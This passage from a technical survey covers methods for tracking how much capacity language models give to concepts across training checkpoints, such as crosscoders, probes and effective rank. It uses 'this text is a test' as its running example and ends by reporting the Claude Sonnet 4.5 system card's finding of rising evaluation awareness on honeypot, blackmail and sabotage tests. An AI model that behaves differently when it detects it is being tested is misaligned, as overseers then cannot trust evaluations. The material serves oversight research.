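The capacities discussed so far mostly come from networks that have finished training. A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, records a division of capacity that may still change.

As Ivanov and colleagues note, every column of a randomly initialised network has nonzero length, so the formula assigns each feature some capacity before training begins. By the earlier approximation for random directions, 20 features in a layer of width 20 start with about 0.51 of a dimension each. This rises to 1 if each feature ends up with its own dimension. With 160 features in the same layer, each starts with about 0.11, and an even split of the full capacity would give each 0.125. The average capacity would then barely change during training, even if the network learned to reconstruct its inputs well.

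### Jumps and rearrangements

Elhage and colleagues tracked capacities in a toy network whose features all had the same importance and sparsity. By the end of training, the features had settled into opposite pairs, in which each feature had a capacity of 1/2. Along the way, some features' capacities jumped between values, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

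The features were interchangeable in the data, so a jump in one feature's capacity could not mean that it had become more important. Comparing two checkpoints from this run would still have shown some features gaining capacity and others losing it.

In another experiment, a network stored six features in three dimensions. The features formed two sets of three, and those in a set always occurred together. Training went through distinct stages, each with a simple change in how the features were arranged. The network first learned roughly what a linear method would, storing what the features in a set had in common, and only later separated them. It often ended with three opposite pairs at right angles, each made up of one feature from each set. Each feature has a capacity of 1/3 when the features in a set point the same way, at right angles to the other set, and 1/2 when they form the opposite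 pairs. The intermediate arrangements varied between runs, so checkpoints from two runs could differ even when the final arrangements were the same.

Capacity can also stay fixed while a network learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained networks to output rescaled copies of 1,024 features, some much more frequent than others. In the networks with superposition, a fixed random matrix compressed the features into a narrower layer, and training changed only the computations after that compression. In a layer of width 512, each feature therefore had about a third of a dimension throughout training.

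Superposition changed the order of learning. Without it, the networks learned frequent features first. In one setting, the tenth most frequent feature took about 13 times as long to learn as the most frequent one, and the hundredth took about 160 times as long. With superposition, the networks learned all the features in parallel. This result may not carry over to language models, which train their embeddings, because these networks left theirs random. But it shows that a network can learn a lot while its capacity curve stays flat.

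### Unfinished training can look like sharing

When networks learn slowly, measuring their allocations too early can mislead. In Bal's undertrained networks, described earlier, features appeared to share dimensions although each could have had its own, and the sharing disappeared with more training. At 95% sparsity, this affected about 8% of the features, roughly a tenth of the proportion at 99%.

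The starting values help explain this. Bal counts a feature as sharing if its capacity is between 0.1 and 0.9. Random columns start at about 0.51, so a feature counts as sharing until training has separated it from the others, which takes longer for rare features. The error in Bal's formula makes the percentages uncertain, but it doesn't affect the results for the finished networks, because their columns all have length 1.

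A rare concept's capacity can rise late in training even if its importance has been constant throughout. The concept's direction does become more separate from those of other concepts, but this may only mean that the network is slow to learn a concept it seldom encounters. "This text is a test" could easily be such a concept. Comparing it with unrelated features that are about as rare would help distinguish slow learning from a change specific to tests.

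### Room for training examples

A network can also give room to individual training examples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the reconstruction network on a limited set of examples that it saw repeatedly. There were 10,000 features, each absent from 99.9% of inputs, and the layer had two dimensions. They defined the dimensionality of training example i as

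D = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²

where hᵢ is the activation vector for the example and ĥᵢ is the unit vector in the same direction. This is the formula for feature capacity with activation vectors in place of columns.

When there were few training examples, their activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, so ten examples would get 2/10 of a dimension each. The feature columns looked scattered, and every feature had a small capacity. When there were many examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest. For intermediate numbers of examples, neither pattern was clear, and the error on new data rose before it fell.

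In the networks trained on little data, the layer was full, but its capacity went to training examples, so measuring only feature capacities would have shown almost nothing.

Adam Jermyn replicated the work in a comment published with the paper and found the same three regimes. His networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn general features, compared with 5,000 in the original. Networks of differing sparsity learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the dataset, and changing the weight decay did not affect this threshold.

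Repeating an example changes what the network stores. When Jermyn included one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored it in place of one of the five features in the pentagon. When he repeated more than five examples, the network stored five of them and none of the features.

Jermyn's explanation compares what the network gains from learning a feature with what it gains from memorising a repeated example. Let T be the number of training examples, N the number of features, and q the fraction of inputs on which each feature is active. Learning one feature helps on qT examples. Memorising an example that appears R times helps with its qN active features each time it appears. The gains are equal when qT = RqN. The sparsity cancels out, leaving R = T/N, which is 3 in his dataset. His experiments roughly supported this for larger values of T/N, where the threshold was about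 0.4 × T/N. At smaller values, memorisation took more than T/N repeats.

By the same reasoning, a language model that saw a benchmark question many times might devote capacity to that question. This would differ from representing the concept "this text is a test", although the two could be hard to separate if all the test inputs came from well-known benchmarks.

Most of these results compare finished networks trained on different amounts of data, but Jermyn also saw reversals within single runs. Some networks close to the threshold memorised a repeated example and later lost it. With 10,000 examples and no repeats, some networks briefly learned general features but lost them by the end of training. A feature can therefore gain and then lose capacity while the data stay the same.

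Researchers can measure the capacity devoted to each training example even when they don't know the network's features. Chris Olah tried this on a network with 512 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. For each example, he used the readout direction that gave the highest score, which makes the measure equivalent to the alternative definition of capacity, hᵢᵀF⁻¹hᵢ, with examples in place of features. Most images scored about the same, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. The network may have memorised these images, though Olah did not establish this.

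### Counting effective features

One way to avoid needing every feature's column is to track a single number for a whole layer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose an effective number of features, which they calculate from the activations of an SAE. For each latent, they add up its activations over a sample of inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives the latent's share, pᵢ. The effective number of features is

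F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. The table shows F for four latents.

| Shares of total activation | Entropy | Effective features, F |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 1.21 | 3.36 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 1.18 |

Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and treat a result above 1 as superposition. In a layer with two neurons, the second row would give 1.68.

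F depends on how strongly and how often latents are active, not on their directions, so it only indirectly measures how much room they take up. If F is above the layer's width, some directions must overlap, because there are more active latents than dimensions. Directions can also overlap when F is below the width. For example, two features stored as an opposite pair in a layer of width 3 share one dimension, but they give an F of at most 2.

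To validate F, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five neurons, at different levels of sparsity. They measured superposition directly from the weights, then trained an SAE on each network and calculated F from its activations. The two measures correlated at 0.94. This supports using F to rank similar networks by how much superposition they have, but it doesn't show that F is accurate as an absolute count.

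F also inherits the problems of SAEs. In a small network trained on an artificial task, as the dictionary grew, F levelled off under a strong enough sparsity penalty but kept growing under a weak one. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing values only when the SAEs have identical settings. They report both about 10,000 and 5,600 effective features for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model of width 512, which is another reason not to read F as a literal count.

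### A falling count at grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has learned its training data. Bereska and colleagues studied it in a network with 48 hidden neurons that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 53. They trained it on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. A network can memorise the answer to every training pair, but this does not help with pairs it has never seen.

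The effective number of features fell sharply when the network began to answer the unseen pairs correctly. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network first used many features to store separate answers, then replaced them with a compact representation of the arithmetic rule. Henighan and colleagues' networks trained on little data differed in a similar way from those trained on plenty, but here the change happened within one training run.

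The evidence comes from a single training run. Across 100 checkpoints, the count also had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a network's complexity. Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so this is much weaker evidence than the same correlation across 100 separate networks would be.

This network became able to add unseen numbers as the total fell. If the pattern holds more widely, a new ability will not always show up as a larger total.

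### Effective rank and the phases of pretraining

Effective rank applies the same entropy formula to the activations themselves, so it doesn't need an SAE. Researchers find the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and calculate each direction's share of the total variance. The effective rank, also known as RankMe, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. If a layer of width 4 has variance shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, its effective rank is 3.36, like the effective number of features in the earlier example.

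Unlike F, effective rank cannot exceed the layer's width. Two features that point in opposite directions contribute variance along only one dimension, so a layer could hold thousands more features than dimensions and the limit would still hold.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank during the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models with published checkpoints. The measurements used the last layer's activations for the final token of each of 15,000 passages of web text. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases.

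| Phase | Effective rank | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | The size of the training updates was still being increased, and the models produced repetitive text |
| Entropy-seeking | Grows two- to threefold | The models' predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short phrases in the training data |
| Compression-seeking | Falls again | The match with short phrases levelled off, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply |

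The phases appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in intermediate layers as well as the last. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression later in its training, so there may be more than three phases. As with grokking, much of the improvement on factual questions came while the total was falling.

To investigate the cause, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear network trained with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models to predict the next token. The network first separated the frequent tokens, and then its representation expanded. When it began to separate the rare tokens, it mostly reused directions that already had high variance. These directions grew fastest, which lowered the effective rank.

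Compression disappeared when all tokens were equally frequent, or when the layer had enough dimensions for every token. It also disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, which produced a steady expansion that levelled off. Elhage, Henighan and Chen and their colleagues all used squared error in their toy networks, so those networks may be a poor guide to the later stages of language-model training.

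The models relied more on lower-variance directions than on those with the most variance. Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions stayed at about 84%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 23%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give.

Effective rank kept changing after pretraining. In Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose when developers trained the model on example answers, and again when they trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This stage also seemed to narrow the range of the model's answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model did better than before with 16 attempts at each problem, but worse with 256.

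Li and colleagues caution that these links between effective rank and ability are correlations. Monitoring is also difficult because a change in training method can raise or lower the total. If the method changed between two checkpoints, it would be hard to attribute a rise or fall to any particular thing the model had learned.

### Tokens, categories and context

A more informative approach is to split the variance into parts. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, groups a model's activations by the token that comes next in the text. The variance then has three parts:

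- differences between broad categories of next token
- differences between tokens in the same category
- differences between contexts that have the same next token.

Suppose a layer holds a single number, the sum of ±1 for the category, ±1 for the token within its category and ±3 for the context, all independent. Their variances are 1, 1 and 9, so the category, token and context account for 9%, 9% and 82% of the total variance. These shares are typical of real models. In 13 of the 14 finished models that Abrahao measured, context accounted for 79–91% of the variance and categories for only 4–12%.

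The shares changed much more during training. For each Pythia model, Abrahao sorted the tokens into ten categories using the final checkpoint and applied the same categories to the earlier ones. Up to step 16, categories accounted for about 3% of the variance. Their share then rose abruptly and peaked at 15–21% within the first 64 to 512 steps, while the context share dipped to 66–68%. Between steps 4,000 and 32,000, the category share fell to about 6% and the context share recovered to above 83%.

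In four of the six model sizes, the category share then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, it rose from 6.5% at step 4,000 to 11.4% at the end of training. The largest model recovered only slightly, and the 1-billion-parameter model did not recover at all, which Abrahao could not explain.

Abrahao repeated the analysis on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model after setting four criteria for a successful replication. The category share was 20.1% after about 1 billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion and 12.4% after 1.3 trillion, then fell to 10.8% by 4 trillion. The results met three of the criteria. They missed the fourth because a different measure, of how tightly the categories cluster, changed in the expected direction but by less than the threshold. Grouping tokens by part of speech produced a curve of the same shape, so the pattern doesn't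 depend on how an algorithm sorted the tokens.

Categories' share of the variance fell from 20% to 6%, but the model may not have lost information about them, because the share would fall by about as much if the rest of the variance quadrupled. Abrahao interprets the drop as the model using more of its variance for context, which it needs to choose between tokens of the same category. Consistent with this, the average activations for different tokens in a category were further apart in finished models when the choice between them depended more on context. But Abrahao did not intervene on any model, so the explanation of the changes during training remains untested.

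### Checkpoints with identical weights

In an earlier version of the analysis, the eight checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model were all copies of the final model, because the loading software had returned the same weights for every request without reporting an error. Abrahao noticed only because the curve was completely flat, and left the model out of the results.

For the OLMo-2 analysis, Abrahao downloaded each checkpoint into its own directory and computed a fingerprint of its weights, which confirmed that all 14 were different. The other Pythia data predate this safeguard, and Abrahao checked only that their curves were not constant. This check would catch a complete failure like the first one, but could miss one or two duplicates among genuine checkpoints.

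This error is especially dangerous in safety monitoring, because a reassuring result would also produce a flat curve. Comparing fingerprints takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before interpreting any lack of change.

### Which concept gained

Even with the right checkpoints, a whole-layer total does not show which concept gained capacity. For example, the layer of width 4 described earlier stored the language of a text as ±3, the day as a circle of radius 1, and whether the text was a test as ±0.5, all at right angles to each other. The table gives this layer's effective rank after different changes.

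| Change to the layer | Variance share of "test" | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1.65 |
| "Test" doubles to ±1 | 9% | 1.94 |
| Language shrinks to ±2.4 | 4% | 1.93 |
| "Test" and language swap values | 88% | 1.65 |

Doubling "test" and shrinking language raise the effective rank by almost the same amount. Swapping the two concepts makes "test" the dominant concept in the layer but leaves the effective rank unchanged. The effective number of features also does not identify which concept grew or shrank, because exchanging the shares of two latents does not change the entropy.

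Abrahao's split provides more detail, but its categories describe the next token. Whether a text is a test is a property of the whole text, so most of its variance would fall under context, along with topic, language, style and everything else that distinguishes passages. The context share of the Pythia models moved by more than 15 percentage points during training. If "this text is a test" grew from 0.1% to 1% of the variance, those larger changes would hide the tenfold increase.

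## Following one concept from checkpoint to checkpoint

To monitor a concept such as "this text is a test", researchers have to find it again in every checkpoint. This is difficult because training can move the concept's direction without changing how the model uses the concept.

Suppose a layer of width 2 stores "test" as (1, 0) and "French" as (0, 1) at an early checkpoint, and as (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) at a later one. The two directions remain at right angles, so each concept keeps a capacity of 1. If the next layer's weights have rotated in the same way, the model computes the same thing as before. But projecting onto the old "test" direction now gives 0.6 for an English test and 0.8 for a French text that isn't a test. Anyone still using that direction would wrongly conclude that the model represents French texts as tests.

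In real models, the direction that represents a feature can turn a long way during training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. Most directions turned sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, ending up nearly at right angles to where they had been, and then rotated more slowly. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, found that directions in Pythia-410M often kept moving even after the features' meanings had stabilized.

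Each SAE training run can produce different latents. For that reason, *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls it error-prone to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and pair up the most similar latents.

### One SAE for every checkpoint

The simplest alternative is to train one SAE, usually on the last checkpoint, and leave it unchanged. Researchers run the same texts through every checkpoint, pass the activations through the SAE, and record how strongly and how often each latent activates.

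The SAE is the same at every checkpoint, so its latents keep their identity. A Cᵢ computed from its decoder columns therefore also stays the same, even if the model changes. Multiplying each column by its latent's average activation at each checkpoint would make Cᵢ vary, but only because the activations had changed.

A fixed SAE also fails when directions drift, and reconstruction error doesn't always reveal the problem. In the example above, the SAE perfectly reconstructs the French text's activation, (0.8, 0.6), as 0.8 of "test" plus 0.6 of "French". The error appears only on the tests, so if one text in a hundred is a test, the average error will hardly change. A fixed SAE is therefore safest over short stretches of training, combined with a check of which texts activate the latent at the start and end of each stretch.

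In SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues train an SAE on the first checkpoint, use its weights to initialize the SAE for the second, and so on. Each later SAE needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, and its columns can follow a drifting direction. They justify this with a proof that a single training step moves the activations only slightly if the learning rate is small enough. But published Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the activations move only slightly from one checkpoint to the next.

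With SAE-Track, Cᵢ can change between checkpoints, but it depends only on the angles between columns because every column has length 1. The weak point is that a latent with the same number at two checkpoints may represent different things. Xu and colleagues examined 256 latents and found that some had shifted from one token to another, or from a token to a broader concept.

### A crosscoder trained on all the checkpoints

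A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Its input is the activations that the same token in the same text produces at every checkpoint. From these it computes a single activation for each latent, then uses a separate set of decoder columns to rebuild each checkpoint's activations. Leaving out constant terms,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU( Σₜ eᵢₜ·aₜ(x) )

âₜ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢₜ

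Here aₜ(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint t, and âₜ(x) is the reconstruction. The vector eᵢₜ reads latent i at that checkpoint, and dᵢₜ is the latent's decoder column there. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, train their crosscoders on the loss

L(x) = Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢₜ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over checkpoints. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the column lengths because training could otherwise lower it just by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to match.

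The lengths ‖dᵢₜ‖ are the main output. If a concept is missing from a checkpoint, a long column there would add to both terms of the loss, so training shrinks it. A latent whose column is short at first and long later probably represents something the model learned in between. Ge and colleagues changed the activation rule and the penalty to get sparser latents, but as a side effect, columns for absent concepts stay slightly above zero. A small positive length is therefore not evidence that the model has the concept.

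To test whether a column's length is meaningful, Ge and colleagues trained a new probe at every checkpoint to predict whether each latent was active. Longer columns went with smaller probe errors, with an average correlation of −0.867. But the labels came from the crosscoder itself, so this shows that length tracks how readable the crosscoder's own latents are, not that a latent matches a concept people have named.

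As He and colleagues point out, we can interpret the shape of a length curve but not its height, because the overall scale of a latent's columns is as arbitrary as in an ordinary SAE. One latent being twice as long as another may therefore mean nothing, even though a latent that doubles in length between checkpoints has changed.

### Capacity at each checkpoint

Because a crosscoder has separate columns for each checkpoint, the capacity formula can be applied to each set in turn:

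Cᵢₜ = ‖dᵢₜ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (dᵢₜ·dⱼₜ)²

Suppose a crosscoder with three latents gives these columns for a layer of width 2.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "Test" | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "Homework" | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| "French" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Capacity of "test" | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Capacity of "test" with every column scaled to length 1 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

At the early checkpoint, the squared signal for "test" is 0.0625 and the squared interference from "homework" is 0.16, which gives 0.0625/0.2225 = 0.28. At the late checkpoint they are 1 and 0.36, which gives 0.74. The last row shows that the smaller overlap with "homework" accounts for only part of this rise. The rest comes from the longer column. A fixed SAE from the early checkpoint would have missed the entire rise, because the old "test" direction has a dot product of 0 with the new one.

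Two studies have done this calculation on trained networks. Ge and colleagues computed each latent's dimensionality, which is the same quantity, at every checkpoint of two Pythia models and reported the totals. In both models, the total fell and then rose around the turning point near step 1,000. In a crosscoder with 98,304 latents on Pythia-160M, the total reached about 70% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or an average of roughly 0.005 of a dimension per latent. The fraction was smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which Ge and colleagues attribute to that crosscoder's smaller dictionary.

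Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, came closer to following individual features. They trained an image classifier on five tasks in sequence, fitted a crosscoder to the five resulting checkpoints, and averaged their measures over the five most important latents for each task. They separate three ways in which a network can lose a feature:

- its direction overlaps more with those of other features
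- its column shrinks, which they call fading
- later layers go on reading the old direction after the feature has moved.

Fading and overlap lower a concept's capacity, but a mismatch between the classifier and columns that have moved does not. Accuracy on each task fell as the classifier learned later ones. Capacity computed with every column scaled to length 1, which removes the effect of fading, stayed largely stable, so overlap was not the main cause. The columns had grown during their own task and shrunk afterwards. Masip and colleagues then built a new classifier from the moved columns, which should have restored accuracy if the mismatch were to blame. Accuracy recovered only for the first task, so fading is the most likely explanation. The researchers call these results preliminary and haven't tested how much the findings depend on the crosscoder.

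The arbitrary scale of the columns is also a problem for Cᵢₜ. Lengthening all of one latent's columns raises its capacity and lowers that of any latent it overlaps with. Scaling every column to length 1 solves this but hides fading. Another option is to multiply each latent's columns by its average activation when active, using the same number at every checkpoint, so that any change in capacity must come from the columns.

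Neither study includes a curve showing how much capacity a language model devotes to one named concept over the course of training. The calculation would be easy to add to an existing crosscoder, but the difficulties with dictionary size, splitting and absorption would still apply.

### Fixed and retrained probes

Researchers who use a probe don't have to choose which latent to follow. They can train one probe and apply it to every checkpoint, or train a new one for each checkpoint on the same labelled texts.

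A fixed probe has the same problem with drift as a fixed SAE. He et al. found a similar problem with the model's own output matrix. They took activations from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", and checked whether the matrix scored "are" above "is". The matrix from step 1,000 was right 80.0% of the time, and the one from the end of training appeared to do better, at 92.5%. But when they corrected for drift by first rotating the final matrix to line up as well as possible with the earlier one, its accuracy fell to 56.6%, which is close to guessing.

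A probe retrained at each checkpoint finds the concept even if its direction has changed, so its accuracy can be compared across checkpoints. That accuracy measures how easily the concept can be read out. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe trained by He and colleagues classified sentence subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A rise in probe accuracy can therefore come well before any change in behaviour.

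Retrained probes need controls, because a probe can succeed even if the model has learned nothing. He and colleagues also trained probes on the untrained network, the prompt's tokens alone, random numbers and shuffled labels. The untrained network is the control that matters most for monitoring, since a probe can read some properties of a text from the network's activations before training begins.

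The methods differ in which of the four meanings of "how much" they can detect.

| Method | Room | Strength or frequency | Ease of readout | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed SAE | No | Yes, if directions stay put | Only along the old direction | Only with an intervention |
| Crosscoder | Yes, from Cᵢₜ | Yes, from activation times column length | Indirectly, from column length | Only with an intervention |
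| Fixed probe | No | Yes, if the direction stays put | Only along the old direction | Only with an intervention |
| Retrained probe | No | Only if built from a difference of averages | Yes | Only with an intervention |

### When a feature starts to affect behaviour

Bayazit and colleagues combined a crosscoder with an intervention. They studied three language models with about a billion parameters each and chose checkpoints where accuracy or the pattern of activations changed markedly. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement, for example, rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training.

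| Model | Tokens seen at the three checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B (multilingual) | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

For each triplet, they trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layer. Then they gave the models sentence openings such as "The octopi", where "have" is correct and "has" is wrong. A latent's indirect effect is how much setting its activation to 0 shifts the log-probabilities towards the wrong word. Testing every latent separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients.

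The Relative Indirect Effect, or RELIE, is a checkpoint's share of a latent's total effect:

RELIEᵢₜ = |IEᵢₜ| / Σₛ |IEᵢₛ|

where s runs over all the checkpoints. If a latent has effects of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, its RELIE values are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

In Pythia, a latent for the word piece "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 across three checkpoints, so it mattered most early on. A latent for plural nouns describing people, such as "students", scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Some of the latents behind the model's accuracy changed between the last two checkpoints, even though the accuracy itself hardly did.

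Bayazit and colleagues checked RELIE by removing the ten most important latents for each task, one at a time, and comparing the damage at two checkpoints. RELIE's average rank correlation with the relative damage was 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for relative column length. RELIE was bound to have an advantage because it estimates the effect that the test measures. Column length did fairly well on average but was sometimes unreliable. On one task, its correlation was only 0.316 between Pythia's two earliest checkpoints.

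RELIE has three limitations. It is a ratio, so effects of 0.1 and 0.2 give the same values as effects of 1 and 2. It also ignores signs, so a latent that favoured the wrong word at one checkpoint and the right word equally strongly at the next would look constant. Finally, it covers only what the crosscoder reconstructs. Replacing Pythia's activations with the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.03 at the first checkpoint but by 0.54 at the last, so the crosscoder probably left out more of what the model used at the last checkpoint than at the first.

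To track the concept "this text is a test" with RELIE, researchers would need a behaviour to measure, such as whether the model refuses a request. They could then find when a latent began to influence refusals in the tested prompts, but not whether it influenced anything else.

### The order in which features appear

The studies broadly agree that simple features come first. Xu and colleagues found latents for single tokens even in the untrained network. These can exist before training because every occurrence of a token starts with the same vector, and random layers don't erase the similarity. Latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed later.

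To follow a concept across checkpoints, Xu and colleagues took the 25 text positions that activated a latent most at the end of training. They then measured how similar the activations at those positions were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with activations at random positions. For most concepts, the similarity rose gradually. Because the positions were chosen at the end of training, the method could not detect a concept that the model learned and later lost.

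Ge and colleagues give more precise timings for Pythia-6.9B. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which detect that a sequence is repeating and help predict how it continues, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did latents that stay active throughout a particular kind of context. Some formed gradually and others abruptly.

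In Bayazit and colleagues' models, grammatical latents replaced those for word pieces. After 6 billion tokens of training, BLOOM had separate latents for the same function in different languages. By 341 billion tokens, the languages shared more latents, and those written in the Latin script shared more than Hindi and Arabic did.

The concept "this text is a test" depends on context and on combining several clues, so it would probably form late even in a model that devotes no unusual capacity to tests. But complexity is too weakly related to timing to predict when the concept will form. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 latents, and the correlation between these ratings and when each latent peaked was 0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

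### New concepts that are not new

The sparsity penalty is one reason a crosscoder can make an old concept look new. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to a checkpoint's activations whenever it is present, and nothing else is active. If the crosscoder reconstructs this vector with length u, the loss is (s − u)² + λu, where λu is the sparsity penalty. The loss is smallest when u = s − λ/2, or u = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept that grows from 0.4 to 2 between checkpoints gets reconstructed lengths of 0 and 1.5, so it seems to be absent from the earlier checkpoint.

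*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this error complete shrinkage and describes a second, latent decoupling, in which different latents represent the same concept in the two models. The paper checks for both with latent scaling, which measures how well a latent that seems to belong to only one model explains the other model's activations. If the latent explains part of the other model's reconstruction error, the penalty has shrunk it. If it explains part of the reconstruction itself, other latents represent its concept in that model. A small positive result may indicate neither error, because overlapping features also produce one.

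Ge and colleagues found a clear case of decoupling over time. Three latents in their largest crosscoder all responded to long repeated passages, but each appeared and vanished abruptly and existed only during its own stretch of training. Almost exactly one such latent was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000, although examining them separately would suggest that the model had acquired a new ability three times. Larger dictionaries produced more of these splits, mostly among frequently active latents. Searching every checkpoint for columns with a cosine similarity above 0.7 linked the split latents, and it would be sensible to run the same search before announcing that a concept has emerged.

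Changing how the crosscoder enforces sparsity also helps. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* recommends BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty on size with a fixed budget of active latents. This removes the incentive to shrink a weak concept to zero, although stronger concepts can still fill the budget and leave it out. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that a standard crosscoder is not trained to separate shared latents from exclusive ones, and that researchers judge which are which afterwards from relative column length.

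*ChronoLens* (2026) uses crosscoders to study language change. It calls a latent specific to one condition only if the latent's column for that condition is at least four times as long as its column for any other. It then tests whether the latent's direction also explains activations in the other conditions, and compares the number of specific latents with the number in null crosscoders. For training checkpoints, a useful null might be two checkpoints saved so close together that little can have changed. The share of latents that seem exclusive to one of them would give a rough false-alarm rate.

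The choice of checkpoints can also create patterns. He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the rows of Pythia-1B's output matrix across 32 checkpoints, and classed 24% of its latents as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%. The timing of the main reorganisation was much more consistent. It fell between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of the 21 crosscoders they fitted to Pythia models with different settings, and in the neighbouring window in the other.

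## What has been measured about situational awareness

Situational awareness includes a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train it and where it is running. Most researchers who look for it inside models study only one part, evaluation awareness. They have measured how active the related directions are, how well a probe can read the concept, and how behaviour changes when they interfere with it. None of the studies computed Cᵢ or any other measure of how much capacity the network devotes to the concept.

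### Two checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model that September, comes closest to tracking evaluation awareness through training. As training went on, the model stated more often that it was probably being tested. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looked for changes in the activations too.

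The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints, then applied it to an early post-training checkpoint and to the final model. They averaged each latent's activation over the tokens in a set of prompts and ranked the latents by how much this average rose from the early checkpoint to the final model. One latent is numbered 1,016,802, so the SAE must have about a million latents or more.

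Four of the eight sets of prompts tested for misbehaviour. Three covered research sabotage, financial crimes and blackmail, and the fourth used synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. Two others asked for the model's opinions and tested whether it told users what they wanted to hear. The last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, were mainly controls.

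Anthropic singled out four latents and labelled them by hand. The table shows where each ranked among the ten latents that rose most on each misbehaviour test. It also includes a fifth latent, which rose on three of the four tests. A dash means the latent was outside the top ten.

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
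| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Of the four latents, only "fake or suspicious content" appears in every column, and "fictional content" appears only for blackmail. Together, they fill 10 of the 40 places. Many of the other latents, such as those for C# code or for colons in structured data, have no obvious connection with tests.

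The controls make the result more convincing. Activations barely changed on the pretraining documents, so the four latents had not become more active on everything. Activations changed a lot on the chat questions, but mostly in latents for conversation format. On the set about telling users what they want to hear, latents for factual explanation rose, which fits the model's improvement on that test.

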